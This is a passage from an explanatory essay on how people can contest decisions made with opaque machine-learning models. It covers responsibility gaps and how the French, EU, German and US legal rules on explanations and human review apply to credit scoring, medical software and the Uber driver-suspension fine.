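The remaining kind of evidence is information the model did not use. A student whose essay a program flags for cheating can show her teacher earlier drafts. The applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the model has no place to enter. On average, extra evidence leads to fewer mistakes if people weigh it correctly. But no model can calculate how much a contract should lower the applicant's risk, so a person at the lender has to judge.

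None of this evidence requires anyone to follow the model's calculations. A lender with an opaque model could still give people much of what they need to contest its decisions, as long as it shows them their records, lets them test corrections and has staff who can overrule the model. This considerably weakens the argument against opaque patterns. A comprehensible model would also not be enough on its own, because an applicant could understand every rule in it and still not know that her file contained another customer's debts.

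### Finding the right question to ask

Some mistakes do depend on what is in the model. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom an employer's model rejects. Either one more year of experience or being white would have got him the job. The usual method looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, so the employer would tell him only about the year of experience. Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection.

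To be sure of finding such a counterfactual, someone has to try changing every combination of the traits that the employer should ignore. A model that rejects a black woman might still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Even if each trait has only one alternative, three traits can be changed in 7 combinations and ten in 1,023. An employer that chooses which result to disclose has a reason to choose a harmless one.

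Other cases require expert knowledge. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would have given a lower risk if he ate meat, which makes sense because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, his thalassaemia is good evidence that he is among the other 5%. To see that, he has to know how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

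Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask a model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and earlier complaints. Vredenburgh had also suggested case workers. A case worker might have asked Behm about his health and past jobs, then checked whether a better result on the personality test would have got him an interview. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone who could ask endless questions might reconstruct the model or work out private facts about other people. Case workers would also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is worth spending. A lender could start by showing people their records, which would be much cheaper.

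*Shaping Our Tools* (2020) argues for designing systems so that professionals such as doctors and lawyers can challenge their output, because transparency and explanations have significant limits there too. A doctor who can question a program's advice during treatment may be able to correct a mistake before it does harm, whereas a loan applicant can usually object only after the lender has refused her.

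### What rule-makers lose

The people who design a decision system also need reasons. Strandburg describes a common division of labour in which a legislature or a company's management sets the goals, rule-makers turn them into criteria, and officials apply the criteria to individual cases. When rule-makers write a rule in words, they can read it and imagine how it might go wrong. Someone drafting a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than 10,000 in the bank might think of a person who has just received compensation for an injury, and add an exception. With an opaque model, she can still test that case, but she has to think of it without a written rule to prompt her.

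Opaque models also make it harder for officials to make exceptions. A court can apply a blood-alcohol limit for drivers without knowing why it was set at that level, because the court has to apply it. But sentencing guidelines in the United States are only advisory, so a judge has to decide whether to depart from them. Strandburg argues that a judge can't decide this sensibly without knowing what the suggested sentence is based on. If it came from an opaque model, the judge wouldn't know whether the model had already allowed for the defendant's age, and might count age twice or not at all.

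Having to explain a rule also tends to improve it. People notice gaps and contradictions when they write out their reasoning, especially if they expect critics to read it. Strandburg points out that rule-makers who use an opaque model can keep much of this benefit. They can still easily explain which part of the decision the model makes, what outcome it predicts, which facts it uses, where its training data came from and how officials should combine its output with other information.

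These choices can matter more than the weights. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether the defendant will commit a serious crime, but the available data may record arrests for any crime. A critic can object to that substitution without knowing anything about neural networks. Strandburg therefore rejects both a general ban on opaque models and the view that they are not really rules and need no explanation. She accepts that rule-makers will still be less able to foresee unusual cases, and that citizens may find some uses unacceptable however well the model performs in tests.

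### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a bank buys a model and wrongly refuses loans to 500 people because of a fault that nobody knew about. Everyone may be telling the truth when the company that built the model says it didn't know how the bank would use it, the bank says it didn't know how the model worked, and the loan officer who signed the letters says she saw only a score.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns its own rules and keeps changing them as it works, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for what it does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they could predict and control them well enough, and the maker and operator of such a machine may both lack that control. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" and thought society would have to face it or give up such machines.

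The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. A lender's model usually stays the same until someone retrains it, so the lender can test it on thousands of invented applicants before it refuses a real one. More importantly, people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't foresee exactly how it would turn out. A haulage company that never checks its lorries' brakes knows it hasn't checked them, even if it can't predict which lorry will crash. Similarly, a lender knows whether it has tested a model and whether anyone understands it. As Strandburg notes, people can fully explain their choice to use an opaque model for a particular decision, so they can answer for it.

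In practice, the trouble often comes from how organisations divide up the work. De Laat recalls four obstacles to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996, before opaque learned models were common. Many people contribute to a computer system, everyone treats faults in software as inevitable, people blame the computer, and developers refuse to answer for their products. De Laat adds opacity as a fifth. Opacity makes the other excuses more convincing, but an organisation can deal with most of them by deciding in advance who answers for what. One reasonable division would be:

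| Who | What they are able to know | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Where the data came from, what the model predicts, how it did in tests | Faults in these, and failing to tell the buyer about them |
| Buyer | Whom it will use the model on and what for | Choosing the model, testing it on those people, and giving them a way to contest decisions |
| Person who signs | Facts about the case that the model lacks | Ignoring such facts, if she had the time and authority to act on them |

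Epic, for example, would answer for training its first sepsis model to predict when doctors would recognise the illness. A hospital would answer for relying on the model's warnings without checking them against its own patients. A doctor who followed a warning despite clear signs that it was wrong would also bear some responsibility, but much less if the hospital had told her to follow every warning.

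The condition in the last row of the table matters because a signature can make it look as though a person decided. If an underwriter has 30 seconds for each case and sees only a risk of 27 in 100, she can't give the applicant reasons and has no real chance to find a mistake. The managers who designed her job should then answer for the decision.

A smaller gap may remain when a bank tests a model carefully, submits it to independent experts, offers a fair way to contest decisions, and still harms someone through a fault that no reasonable check would have found. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the bank can still owe the person an explanation of what happened, a corrected decision and compensation, just as a haulage company may owe compensation for a crash after a well-maintained brake fails.

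A buyer that didn't know about a model's fault has a much weaker excuse if it agreed not to be told how the model was built and tested. Strandburg reports that many public bodies buy models from outside companies under confidentiality agreements that can prevent them from finding this out. She argues that public bodies should not agree to keep the training data's sources or the test results secret, though the company may have good reason to protect some technical details.

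## What the law requires of decisions based on opaque patterns

Even when a lender has a moral duty to give a refused applicant reasons, the law may require much less. Few legal rules mention whether people can understand a model. Some rules require an organisation to understand a pattern before acting on it, some require it to give reasons afterwards, and others require a person to take part in the decision.

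### French public decisions

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law allowing public authorities to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that some algorithms revise their own rules as they learn, so an authority might not know which rules it had applied. They took the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether French laws are constitutional.

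The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law, but only because it came with these safeguards:

1. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, if she asks, describe its main characteristics. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it can't let the algorithm decide alone.
2. She can appeal to the authority, which then can't rely on the algorithm alone. If she goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
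3. The algorithm can't use sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion.
4. The authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to her, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case.

The Conseil concluded from the last safeguard that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. A tax office could avoid this ban by training a neural network, testing it and then freezing its weights, but it would still have to explain in detail how the network had handled each case. The Assemblée nationale amendment that added this duty was meant to stop authorities from making automated decisions with algorithms they can't explain, and it gave deep learning as an example.

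A post-hoc method such as LIME only approximates what the network did, so it probably wouldn't let the tax office explain in detail how the network treated one taxpayer. The French rule therefore comes close to banning opaque models where the algorithm decides alone, but its ban on self-revising algorithms doesn't apply if an official takes part. According to a French report published by Vie publique, a government information site, courts and researchers have questioned how much officials contribute to such "partially automated" decisions.

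### American medical software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts medical software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. The software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. It must also support their decisions, work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies, and not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.

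Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doctors don't have to follow a model's calculations to "independently review" its recommendations. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software produces its recommendations, which data they used and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The FDA recommends the same kind of description however complex the software is, and lists machine learning among the possible methods. The guidance isn't legally binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

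An opaque model could therefore qualify for the exemption. The FDA says it helps doctors to see how the software's logic applied to a particular patient, which is harder with an opaque model. But a description of the data can be useful even without that explanation. Doctors would have learned from it that the pneumonia network was trained only on hospital patients, though they would not have learned about the problem with asthma.

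The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry lacks time to review the software's advice and is more likely to follow it uncritically. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, the rules would apply in full. Sepsis warnings would presumably also count as urgent. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not defined which decisions are time-critical.

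Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption is still legal, but it is a medical device, and the FDA can require its developer to show that it is safe and effective. Developers can therefore either give doctors enough information to check the advice or accept regulation, which is roughly what London's comparison with drugs would suggest. The Swedish mammography program would be a device in the United States even if radiologists could follow it, because it analyses images.

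### When a credit score is itself the decision

European law has concentrated on what people can find out after a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Credit scores exposed a gap in this right. A credit bureau could say that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions, but the bank usually didn't know how the bureau had calculated the scores.

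In the case that closed this gap, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how its method worked, but would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that a score can itself be an automated decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this is so if the bank or landlord receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

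The applicant could now demand an explanation from SCHUFA, the company able to explain the score, if the bank had relied heavily on it. But the Court only interpreted the GDPR; it did not order SCHUFA to disclose anything. A German court still had to decide the case using that interpretation.

### Procedure and principles, not the algorithm

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the bureau gave her information that suggested her credit was very good, and told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

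An expert appointed by a court in Vienna listed what CK would need in order to understand the score and check the bureau's account. The Court of Justice did not go through this list item by item, but its ruling has these consequences:

| What CK might want | Can she get it? |
|---|---|
| The facts about her that went into the score | Yes, under her general right to see her data |
| The profile that the phone company actually received | Yes, if the bureau had kept it from her |
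| The reason it differed from what the bureau told her | Yes, as part of the explanation |
| The mathematical formula | Not necessarily, and the formula alone would not be enough |
| The value the bureau gave to each fact about her | Only as far as she needs it to understand how the bureau used her data |
| Other people's scores, to check hers against | The bureau must give them to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see |

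The Court held that the bureau must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form that she can easily understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The bureau also can't excuse itself by saying its calculations are too complex.

The word "actually" matters for opaque models, because a decision tree that agrees with a neural network 90% of the time describes principles that the network may not have applied to CK. But the Court also suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different facts about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so a company could provide it without understanding its model. It might not reveal a mistake in CK's file, but she could look for one using her separate right to see her data.

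Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides by weighing the company's interests against the applicant's. Austria's law, which generally denied people access to trade secrets, was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit bureau four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

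### Four claimants against SCHUFA

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won its appeals, but the judges' reasons will help people who make such claims in future. News reports stressed different sides of this outcome. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, called it a decision in favour of the data collectors, while Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, emphasised what SCHUFA had lost.

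In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a list of the data it stored about them and the scores it had sent to other companies over the past year. The letters included a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history, as well as a "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for the person concerned. But the claimants didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the ratings or how much each one counted towards the score.

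The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled partly in the plaintiffs' favour in October 2025, but the Federal Court set aside those parts of the rulings and sent the cases back. Hesse (2026) reports in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that, for now, SCHUFA doesn't have to give them any more information.

SCHUFA must explain to a claimant how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other, but only if the score was decisive in whether a bank or shop would deal with them. In that case, it can't refuse merely by saying that its method is a business secret. The judges doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, since no bank or shop receives it. The claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague.

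Applicants may struggle to show that a score was decisive, because they rarely know how a bank reached its decision. The judges made this easier by finding that six higher regional courts had demanded too much proof from consumers. But someone still has to investigate how the bank used each score before SCHUFA has to explain anything. It would be simpler for applicants if banks had to say in every refusal how much the score counted.

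The required explanation should be fairly easy to give if a score is a weighted sum of ratings. With a neural network, the influence of one type of data may depend on all the others, so the bureau would have to find an accurate way to describe their combined effect on a claimant's score.

### Newer European rights

The EU has since added two rights that also apply when a person has taken part in the decision. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud do not, so a customer whose card was blocked by a bank's fraud filter could not use Article 86 to ask for an explanation. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same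 right.

Article 86, like most of the Act, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For systems such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. People may find it hard to rely on Article 86 before then, because it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system.

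The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, is more useful to a refused borrower. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether she can repay, she can ask for a person to explain the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. She can also put her own case and ask the lender to review the decision. This right is easier to use than the one the SCHUFA claimants relied on, because she doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive. But the directive doesn't cover mortgages.

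### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards.

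Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can find these reasons in a scoring system by comparing the applicant's points for each fact with the average for people who only just passed, then reporting the facts on which she fell furthest below that average. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. For the applicant with a low income and two missed payments, a lender would probably give both facts as reasons. She would then notice if the missed payments were not hers, so in this respect the American duty works better than a single counterfactual.

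But the law doesn't require a lender to tell an applicant how or why a fact counted against her, so a notice can simply list "length of residence". She can't tell from this whether she has lived at her address for too short a time, or how long would be enough.

The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the facts its model used, which makes opaque models riskier. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that not understanding its own algorithm doesn't excuse a lender. The bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that a lender may be unable to check their accuracy when its model is hard to interpret. A large lender that gave one applicant in ten the wrong reasons could break the law thousands of times a year.

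The CFPB has retreated from much of its earlier policy and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, not the bureau's guidance. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to stop treating unintended harm to a group as discrimination would not change the duty either. Lenders may reasonably expect fewer investigations, but applicants can still sue.

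### Reasons from American government agencies

American administrative law requires agencies to justify their decisions, and courts can overturn arbitrary ones. Coglianese and Lehr argue that agencies can meet this standard with machine learning, because courts have never demanded a complete account of how officials think. They say an agency usually needs to show only that its algorithm serves a lawful goal and works well in tests, and that the agency has used it as intended. Courts also tend to defer to agencies on technical questions.

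They apply similar reasoning to the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Since 1976, courts have judged procedures by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, and the burden on the government of adding safeguards. An agency can show, by measuring error rates, that an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces. This is a strong argument about error in general, but it is weaker for people like Behm, who have evidence that their own cases are unusual.

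American courts have asked for more than good test results. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, but not as the deciding factor, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. The defendant could check the facts that went into his score but not the formula. In 2017, a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim against the use of secret performance scores in dismissals, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Both cases were mainly about secrecy. Coglianese and Lehr's argument better fits a published model that is too complex to follow, since outside experts could at least rerun the calculation.

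### A person in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if a law authorises it, or if that person has explicitly agreed. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.

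Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities agreed in 2017 that a token review by a person does not count as human involvement. Article 22 therefore still applies to a company whose underwriter has 30 seconds for each case and approves whatever the screen shows. The SCHUFA ruling goes further by treating a score as an automated decision in itself if a bank draws strongly on it, even though an employee signs the letter.

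Some governments have relaxed this kind of rule or want to. Since February 2026, British organisations can automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, though stricter rules remain for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. In October 2026 Rijo still gave the existing text as the law. California, by contrast, is adding duties for automated decisions that apply from January 2027.

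### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. This is the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, but the case had little to do with opacity. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. They had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently, and those drivers lost their income from the platform.

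The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these counted as automated decisions because no person took part in them. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, so a court may still reduce or cancel the fine.

Uber considers the fine disproportionate. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives the company's figure of 126 drivers in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and all the drivers whom Uber suspended temporarily, so dividing the fine by it, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading. The authority has not published a total number of affected drivers.

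A rule that blocks every driver whose average rating falls below a certain number is easy to understand. Uber could have shown drivers this rule in the app and still broken Article 22 by applying it without human involvement. Article 22 does allow a company to use a network that nobody understands if its staff properly review each decision. Staff would find it hard to do this well without knowing what had influenced the network, but Article 22 does not require them to know.

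### A ban or a price

None of these rules bans opaque patterns in general. The French rule comes closest, and a public authority can avoid it by involving an official. Elsewhere, the law makes opaque models more expensive by requiring organisations to test them, explain their outputs or pay people to review them.

The cost of explaining and reviewing an opaque model's decisions can be low compared with the benefit of its accuracy. Suppose a lender refuses 30,000 of its 100,000 applicants a year, and its staff need ten minutes longer to explain and review each refusal if the model is opaque. This takes 5,000 extra hours, which cost 200,000 at a wage of 40 an hour. If each wrong decision costs the lender at least 1,000, the opaque model covers this expense by avoiding 200 mistakes, or 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The opaque model is therefore worth the expense if it is three points more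 accurate than a comprehensible one, but the lender would save money with the comprehensible model if there is almost no gap.

This result seems sensible because it discourages opacity where people gain little from it. But the calculation includes only the lender's costs, and a wrongly refused applicant may lose much more than 1,000. The result also depends on the lender doing the extra work, and a company can instead pay for a few seconds of token review and hope that no regulator looks closely.

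Many companies would probably face no consequences for breaking these rules, because the rights depend on people willing to insist on them. CK obtained a binding decision in October 2019 that the credit bureau owed her an explanation. More than five years later, she was still in court trying to enforce it, in a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.
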